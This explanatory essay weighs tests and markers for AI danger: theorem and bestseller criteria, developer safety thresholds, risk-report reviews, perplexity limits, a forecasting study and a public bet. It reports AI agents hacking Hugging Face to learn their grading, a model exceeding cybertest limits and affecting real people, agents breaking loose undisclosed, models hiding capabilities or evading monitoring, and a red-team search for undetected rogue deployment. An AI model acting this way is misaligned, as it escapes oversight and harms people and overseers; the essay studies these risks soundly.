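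If Aaronson is right, a failed test should reassure people more than a passed test should alarm them. His claim makes the marker very probable if AI is on a dangerous course, say 0.95, but leaves open how probable it is if AI is on a benign course. If the latter probability is 0.5, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the marker raises a 2% belief in catastrophe only to 3.7%, while its absence by the deadline lowers the belief to 0.2%.

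### Would a dangerous AI need broad skill?

Aaronson was puzzled by people who thought GPT both unimpressive and terrifying. In 2023, over a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in scaling up AI. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked why, if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, a smarter GPT-5 wouldn't be safer. One answer is that people rely more on a system as it improves. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the total number of mistakes rises fivefold.

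One of his readers, Alexis Hunt, gave the example of an engineer who uses a flawed AI instead of checking the plans for a building, which then collapses and kills people. Hunt blamed the engineer's negligence more than the AI. Accidents like this show that an AI can be dangerous without great skill. They don't refute the first premise, which concerns catastrophes that people are actively trying to prevent.

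Deliberate misuse is a more serious objection. A person who wants to poison a city may have the money and equipment but lack one piece of knowledge, which an AI could supply without being good at anything else. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had made a drug-design program seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have had to make the substances, but the program had no other skills.

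AI agents that aren't brilliant may also be dangerous in large numbers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. The agents got in even though they were bad at hiding their traces.

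The first premise is therefore plausible for an AI that acts against people's wishes and has to overcome sustained resistance, but much weaker for an AI that helps a determined person.

### Would it impress anybody first?

Even if AI must become impressive before it becomes dangerous, the warning could be short. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. An annual test could have missed the whole transition.

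The public may also not see the impressive system. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models too. A model might also hide its abilities. Anthropic's argument about misalignment (roughly, a model having aims its developers did not want) starts with the claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report lists as a limitation of this argument that these capabilities could be stronger than the company believes.

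A model would have difficulty hiding all its abilities, because training rewards it for doing well and millions of users give it tasks. But it could prove theorems and write fiction openly while concealing only how well it evades monitoring. Its work would then impress people without warning them about the ability that matters for judging whether it is dangerous.

### Are these achievements signs of broad skill?

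A program can prove an important theorem without being good at anything else. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. EQP searched for eight days to find the proof, and it could only manipulate equations.

A theorem from a general-purpose model is better evidence, since the same model can also write code and operate other software. But its skills may still be very uneven, a pattern known in the field as jaggedness. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in a separate research task it chose poor measures of success.

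Jaggedness can also cause people to underestimate danger. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical of many warnings about AI catastrophe, admit that they underplayed jaggedness. As a result, they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Someone who was waiting for a good AI novel as a sign of danger would also have underestimated that progress.

One system passing several different kinds of test would be better evidence of breadth. The sample criteria for the novel and the history articles have likelihood ratios of 1.33 and 1.5. If the results were independent on each course, passing both tests would multiply the odds by 2 and raise a 2% belief to 3.9%. They are probably not independent, because the same general ability helps with both. If a system that passes the history test were certain to pass the novel test too, passing the novel test would add nothing,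 and the belief would rise only to 3%.

A more informative test would look for breadth within a single task. For example, an AI halfway through a software project might run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognise that it is unsolved, develop the missing theory and finish the software. If AI did this often, in many fields and without people steering it towards suitable problems, it would be able to do research by itself. The Riemann proof doesn't show this, because a mathematician guided the work for months.

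### What would it do with the skill?

All three tests measure capability, which is what a system can do when it is made to try. Danger also depends on propensity, which is what the system tends to do when it has the choice. Bensinger and colleagues, who expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, also treat the two separately. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, and then that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

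An AI's theorems can't show whether it tends to exceed the limits it is given, but a cybersecurity test has provided some direct evidence of this propensity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

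Human users can also supply the harmful aim. If millions of people have access to a system, some will want to misuse it, so its own propensities matter less than whether its safeguards stop them. The fourth premise is therefore fairly likely to hold for public models with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. But the risk of misuse doesn't make an ability to prove theorems dangerous, because that ability is of little use to criminals.

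### False alarms and misses

A test gives a false alarm when a harmless system passes it. It misses a system that could do serious harm if that system fails it or arrives before any system has passed. The table gives an example of each. Its last entry comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of the same name was published.

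| Test | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| New theorem | EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 and could do nothing else | The drug-design program proposed VX in 2022 and could not have proved a theorem |
| Bestseller | The top-earning self-published novel that a detector flagged as partly AI-written sold well, with no sign that it harmed anyone | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when no AI was known to have written a bestseller |
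| Historical research | Aeneas dates and restores Latin inscriptions and cannot act outside that task | Anthropic's Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state by March 2026, before any AI had passed a fair test of historical research |

All three false alarms depend on loose wording. Aeneas would fail a test that required ten original articles, and the flagged novel would fail one that excluded human co-authors. But stricter wording delays the first pass, so dangerous systems have more time to appear before it happens. The misses involve chemistry and hacking, which none of the three tests measures, so rewording the tests would not prevent them.

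### Measuring dangerous abilities directly

AI developers measure such abilities themselves. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each ability, "High" and the more severe "Critical". The table paraphrases the "High" thresholds.

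| Ability | OpenAI's "High" threshold | How developers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Expert questioning, and trials that compare people with and without the model |
| Hacking | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Contests in which it must retrieve protected data from a simulated network |
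| AI research | The model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Difficult programming and research tasks, and records of how much work AI does inside the company |

At the "Critical" level, a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, attack well-protected systems without human help, or fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers the same three areas. A model reaches one of its thresholds for AI research if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. In 2025 Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and had no formal threshold for hacking. The company has since revised its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report*.

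In one such measurement, a 2025 trial, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored 63%. The trial tested only planning, but its result is much closer to a specific harm than a novel is. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's head, Dario Amodei, also attributes its strict biological safeguards partly to "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

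Many of these tests are becoming too easy for current models. METR's 38 tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, meaning that models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

Without such tests, whether a model has crossed a threshold is a matter of interpretation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. METR had seen extensive private data and still could not be sure. Outsiders have less evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at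 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

The frameworks also leave developers considerable freedom. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

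Ability is only one part of what these tests would need to cover. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* divides the question of whether AI could already go rogue inside an AI company into means, motive and opportunity. Uplift trials and hacking contests measure means. Developers test motive by putting models in situations that tempt them to misbehave, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that training may simply have taught models to do well on such tests. To test opportunity, a researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment undetected. This exercise doesn't depend on a model behaving naturally, though a person may overlook routes that an AI would find.

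### Why limited ability is still the main reassurance

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but this judgment still depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

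The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. Limited ability had already supported the low-risk verdict in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

This reassurance may not last, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of being misaligned enough to try, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it does. If these figures are independent, the risk is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2%. Now suppose that a later model has a 90% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, but is no more likely to be misaligned or to get past the safeguards. The risk is then 9%, or 45 times as high. Any developer whose case for safety rests mainly on its models'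 limited ability faces this problem.

Passing a capability marker doesn't show that an AI is dangerous, but it can weaken the argument that the AI is too limited to be dangerous, which is the best reason to care about these markers. How much it weakens the argument depends on which missing abilities the argument depends on. If METR is reassured because models cannot reliably manage research projects that last several weeks, a theorem that took a model weeks of unaided work would greatly weaken that reassurance, while a popular romance would hardly affect it.

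### Limiting models by how well they predict text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which doesn't depend on any single achievement and which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier.

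Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of writing. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

**loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)**

**perplexity = e^loss**

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Better prediction also lets the text be stored in less space, so *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor. It argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence pretraining produces.

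*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises the figures Pachocki's post gives for OpenAI's models. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. The theorem test thus helped to show what abilities a given loss corresponds to.

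Perplexity avoids many of the difficulties of the other tests. It doesn't require a panel of judges or a decision about how much human help to allow, and a developer can measure it before the model has done anything in the world. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee doubts that it is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computing power alone, because developers are learning to do more with the same computing power.

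Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the evidence, including scores on a general index of capability:

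| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would have treated the models in each of these groups as almost identical.

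Kaplan also objects that, once a limit was in force, developers could change their measured loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the evaluation. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict and which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

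Kaplan's evidence is strong enough to show that loss should not be the only limit. He proposes combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are harder to measure than loss but more closely connected to losing control of AI.

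Perplexity could still be useful as one of the measures, because under OpenAI's proposal the limit would only determine when a developer has to prove that its safeguards are good enough. Perplexity wouldn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

### Waiting for actual harm

The simplest alternative is to wait until AI hurts somebody. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that one major tragedy might persuade him to support a pause. He wanted to reserve the phrase "dangerous alignment failure" for cases in which AI had harmed a person or helped someone do wrong. He worried that the public would stop listening if researchers raised the alarm over every rude chatbot.

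A criterion based on harm can be met before a catastrophe happens. Aaronson suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm from AI reached about 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Road crashes alone kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, which would put the threshold at roughly 12 deaths a year.

Harm is also hard to attribute. Hunt's collapsed building could count as an AI disaster or as an engineer's negligence. Hunt expected AI to cause few clear tragedies but "a lot of statistics", such as biased hiring decisions, where individual victims are hard to identify. The kind of harm matters too, since twelve deaths from bad medical advice would be a good reason to regulate medical advice but weak evidence that AI will escape human control.

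Whether this approach gives enough warning depends on how quickly the harms grow. If the worst incident each year were ten times as bad as the year before, it would take five years to go from an incident that killed ten people to one that killed a million. If each were a thousand times as bad, it would take less than two. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual growth and point out that the rogue agents of 2026 became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm. But Yudkowsky and colleagues write that agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May and that the company did not disclose this until the end of July. Known incidents are also likely to involve the clumsier agents, since a skilful one would be harder to catch.

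A compromise is to wait for a near miss, an event that shows means, motive and opportunity together but need not hurt anyone:

> By 31 December 2028 an AI agent will break into a computer system that nobody told it to enter, and will delete or falsify records so that its developer fails to notice the break-in for at least 30 days. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's logs will confirm both the break-in and the concealment. If this happens, I will raise my probability that AI causes a catastrophe before 2050 from 2% to about 6.7%. If this doesn't happen, I will lower that probability to about 0.8%. If no major developer gives an evaluator such access, the test is void.

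These figures assume that evaluators have a 0.7 probability of finding such an event if AI is on a dangerous course and 0.2 if it is on a benign one. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, much higher than for the novel. The test's weakness is that an agent might hide its traces so well that nobody finds them. Evaluators could estimate how often this would happen by staging break-ins and counting how many the developer's monitors catch. If the monitors caught only half as many as the figures assume, both probabilities would halve, and reaching the deadline without a discovery should lower the 2% only to about 1.5%.

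## How opponents can agree on a test in advance

A test can settle a dispute only if both sides accept it before they know the result. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked for such tests. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. The study is still useful because the participants wrote down which events would change their minds, and AI has since brought about at least one of them.

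The sceptical group had nine superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and two experts. The concerned group had 11 researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the field. Everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

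### The search for a crux

Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change somebody's estimate. Nearly all the questions had to have an answer by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

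For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the probability for a "no" from conservation of expected evidence. They then calculated how much each person could expect to learn:

**value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)**

Each D measures how far an answer would move the person's belief, from p to q:

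**D = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))**

One participant, whom the study calls Yael, began with a 22.9% probability of catastrophe. Yael gave a 31.5% chance of a "yes" to the question of whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would raise Yael's probability of catastrophe to 30.5%, and a "no" would lower it to 19.4%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0066 for a "yes" and 0.0016 for a "no", so the value of information is about 0.0032. An infallible oracle who told Yael whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.234 on the same scale, so the METR question is worth about 1.35% as much.

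A question can also bring two people's estimates closer together. A sceptic called Blake began at 0.2%, 22.7 percentage points below Yael. Blake's estimate would hardly change whatever METR found, so a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30.3 points and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the study combined into 22.2%. At that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The study's own logarithmic measure of disagreement falls by about 5%.

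That modest reduction made the METR question the best shared crux in the study, the strongest for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. It works mainly by reassuring the concerned group if METR finds nothing. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a "yes" only 1% likely.

### Which questions mattered to whom

The table gives the value of some of the questions to the median member of each group, as a share of what the oracle would be worth.

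| Question, with an answer due by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Will superforecasters put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will METR find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will top superforecasters be 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0% | 2.43% |
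| Will two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year? | 0% | 2.04% |
| Will AI solve a famous mathematical problem? | 0% | 0.29% |
| Will AI alone write five review articles for good journals and five top-ten apps? | 0% | 0% |

Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose reasoning they trusted became more or less worried, the participants would probably assume that those people had seen good evidence, rather than simply follow them.

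The questions in the last two rows are the study's closest to the theorem, bestseller and history tests, and they did badly. The mathematics question asked whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, to a Millennium Prize Problem, or to an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%.

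It has now happened, three years early. OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, followed in November. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, makes the formal decision, but it is hard to see how they could answer "no". Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The median sceptic in effect said in 2023 that it would not be, by giving the study's question a value of zero.

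This was consistent with the sceptics' other views. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The concerned group's figure was 88%. People who already expect such powerful AI have little reason to be alarmed when AI proves a theorem, though they might be surprised that it happened so soon.

Several other questions depend on surveys in 2030, so they can't be resolved yet. The METR question stays open until the end of that year, and a "yes" requires evidence of all three abilities. The answer to another question may depend on its wording. It asked whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system sought power, and it counted hacking without human direction as seeking power. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Even if OpenAI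 then stopped the agents, a judge would have to decide whether that counts as disabling the system.

### Why neither side moved

Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason why the two groups still disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and in a final survey both groups summarised the other side's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their risk estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said.

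Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, in the next thousand years. Because the dispute spans centuries, events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about it.

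The sceptics also wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that long chains of events rarely happen as people imagine. Some concerned participants argued instead that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. No single observation can settle which of these ways of reasoning is better.

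People are also poor at predicting how events will change their beliefs. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing $10 billion of damage. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour on a nearly identical question, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned group had also often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet the political reaction to AI lowered several of those estimates within weeks. Anyone who signs a criterion should write down the promised change of belief, then work it out again a week later without looking at the first answer.

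Each group had only 11 people, so the exact ranking of most questions is unreliable. When the researchers resampled the participants to simulate other possible groups, only a few questions stayed near the top. The mathematics question's low value to sceptics is more believable than the order of the questions above it, because it fits the reasons sceptics gave for not being worried.

### Matching the test to the doubt

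The questions appear more informative when each person can choose their own. Each participant's most informative question was worth 9.5% of the oracle for the median sceptic and 5.3% for the median concerned participant. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the highest of many rough estimates tends to be an overestimate. They still suggest that opponents should begin by asking why a particular person is not worried.

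Two people can both put the risk of catastrophe at 2% for different reasons. One, a capability sceptic, sees a 4% chance that AI will become able enough to cause a catastrophe and a 50% chance that it would then do so. The other is 95% sure that AI will become able enough but expects it to behave well, and sees only a 2.1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. If the sceptic raises the 4% to 8% because of a new theorem, their estimate of the risk doubles to 4%. Even if the other person becomes certain that AI will be able enough because of the same theorem, their estimate rises only to 2.1%.

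Evidence of how a model tends to behave would do more to persuade someone who expects AI to behave well. One example would be a model exceeding its limits without encouragement, especially in ordinary use. Others accept that AI may be both capable and hostile but trust people to keep it under control. Staged break-ins would be a better test for them.

### Why demonstrations often fail

Researchers sometimes try to persuade sceptics by setting up an experiment in which a model does something alarming. A sceptic who understands the system can usually explain the result afterwards, arguing that the model followed its training and instructions, so nothing surprising happened and there is no reason to worry more.

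This reply is sometimes right. In 2023 somebody told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it made plans to do so. This showed that the agent would attempt what it was told, which few people doubted, but it was very weak evidence about what an AI would do under ordinary instructions.

Almost anything a program does looks inevitable once somebody has explained it, so sceptics should be asked for a prediction before the experiment. If a sceptic gives a 5% chance that a model will switch off its monitoring, and it does, they cannot fairly call the result obvious. If they say 95%, the experiment is the wrong test for them and both sides can skip it. It also helps to test a claim that sceptics have actually made and to quote it beside the result, because a demonstration against an opinion nobody holds won't change anyone's mind.

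Experiments on a model also cannot resolve doubts about how people will act. Someone may believe that no company would release a system that might kill thousands, or that a government would step in first. Evidence for or against these beliefs has to come from what companies and governments do, such as whether developers delay a release when a safety test goes badly. And nobody can safely demonstrate an AI taking over the world. Even tests meant to improve safety can cause harm, as when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during one in 1986.

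The first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, would have convinced almost anyone who doubted that such a bomb was possible, because it produced the very effect in question. Most AI demonstrations, however, produce only a small or artificial version of the feared behaviour, so the audience still has to accept an argument that connects the demonstration to the behaviour itself. Sceptics have good reason to be demanding about that argument, because if people could gain influence from warnings without evidence, anyone could seek power by announcing a danger that nobody could check.

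However, a demonstration may be worth doing if it changes the minds of a few officials who decide what developers must do, even if it doesn't persuade the most determined sceptics.

### A bet with ten tasks

A bet can also hold people to a prediction, but only if its terms are clear. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus's open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, invited Musk to bet on it, after an investor, Damion Hankejh, had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The letter did not say how to measure whether a machine was smarter than every human. A later review, *2025 in AI predictions*, rated a similar forecast by Musk "mostly false" but found it difficult to judge because AI's abilities were so uneven. The same difficulty could have led to a legal dispute over the $10 million.

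Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, was able to agree on a test with his next opponent, Miles Brundage. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

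Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, p, satisfies p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000, which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. The terms therefore suggest he was very confident. It is much harder to infer Marcus's beliefs, because the bet favors him whenever Brundage's chance is below 91%, and the contract says readers should not infer them from the odds. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss is about $16,260. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result will decide only which charities benefit.

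The tasks vary greatly in how much they leave to the judges:

| Task | What is easy to check | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Facts about the plot and characters | Whether the AI knows when to laugh |
| Understand a new novel | Answers about the plot | Whether it grasps what the text only implies |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Their length and accuracy | Whether they are as good as the New York Times's |
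| Learn a new video game | The time taken and puzzles solved | What counts as mastering "the basics" |
| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the briefs are persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | The number of lines and any bugs found | How hard to look for bugs |
| Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | Very little | Whether they are "Pulitzer-caliber" |
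| Write screenplays | Very little | Whether they are "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make scientific discoveries | Often, whether the result is correct | Whether it is "Nobel-caliber" and shifts a paradigm |
| Formalise mathematical proofs | Whether a proof checker accepts all 20 | Which papers to use |

Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win, so at least one of the eight must be the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. The result could therefore depend on the meaning of the word "caliber".

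Even the people who award the prizes can disagree about that. In 2012 a jury nominated three novels for the Pulitzer Prize for fiction, but the board chose none of them. The judges of the bet could reduce the problem by deciding now how they will compare an AI's book with recent winners and finalists, and by reading them all blind.

### Discretion, costs and amendments

Marcus and Brundage must both approve the judges, who may consult anyone and take months over their verdict. This is sensible for tasks that no rule can define, but neither man can know exactly what he has agreed to. For example, the judges must decide how general the AI has to be. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, and the contract doesn't define how much.

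The contract handles well the possibility that nobody tries a task. The judges are to ask whether AI *could* perform each task with modest resources, which the contract sets at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage therefore will not lose merely because no company expected to profit from an AI that writes obituaries. However, the judges may have to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody has run. For the books, they will also have to reconcile the ten person-weeks of work with the requirement of "little or no human involvement". Presumably people may spend that time preparing the system but not writing the book.

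Two amendments made the tasks clearer. The first set the New York Times's obituaries as the standard for the length and quality of biographies and obituaries, which the original wording had required to be "engaging". The second, larger amendment changed the proof task, which had required AI to formalise "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. Such a proof could have relied on thousands of pages nobody had yet formalised. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the task. Under the new terms, the AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can connect to them by reading at most N further pages. The contract lists N as still to be announced.

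### Where the bet stands

The bet has a little more than a year to run. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. The bet is easier for AI because it allows more than one system and two more years. Brundage's case rests on the "strong confidence" the contract attributes to him.

Events in 2026 have improved Brundage's chances most on the proofs. An Anthropic model's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was much longer and harder than formalising a typical paper would be, although one success doesn't guarantee 20 out of 20. Of the three tasks that depend on "caliber", his best chance is probably the discoveries. The judges would have to accept a theorem as a *scientific* discovery, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. They would also have to decide how much human help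 to allow. Marcus's view in November, that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, would rule out that proof. The unit distance result and the invariant subspace paper would still be eligible, but the judges might not think that either shifted a paradigm.

### What the bet leaves out

The bet measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G". None of the ten tasks tests whether an AI would harm anyone, and neither man has promised to become more or less worried about AI if he loses. They may not disagree much about the danger, since Brundage thinks rapid progress needs "brakes" and Marcus worries about progress that outpaces work on aligning AI with human values.

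Two people who do disagree about the danger could reuse the tasks and the judges but would need an extra clause. If one of them puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 2%, it might read:

> If the judges find that AI can perform at least eight of the tasks, the worried party will raise their probability that AI causes a catastrophe before 2050 from 20% to 24%, and the unworried party will raise theirs from 2% to 3.8%. If the judges find that it cannot, the worried party will lower theirs to 18%, and the unworried party will lower theirs to 1.8%.

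For these numbers to average out correctly, the worried party must give AI a one-in-three chance of success and the unworried party one in ten. A party that finds its figure absurd should correct the clause before signing. Success would widen the gap between the parties from 18 points to 20.2, while failure would narrow it to 16.2. They would probably have to add a question about how AI behaves to come much closer together.

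## When a test is met: changing one's mind or changing the test

When an AI meets a test, the person who proposed it can change their mind or propose a harder test. People have so often chosen the harder test that the habit has a name, the AI effect, which is the tendency to stop counting a skill as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in *Machines Who Think* (2004) that once a problem is solved, people no longer treat the solution as evidence of intelligence. She called this an "odd paradox", because other fields absorbed the successes and AI researchers kept only the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as "just computation".

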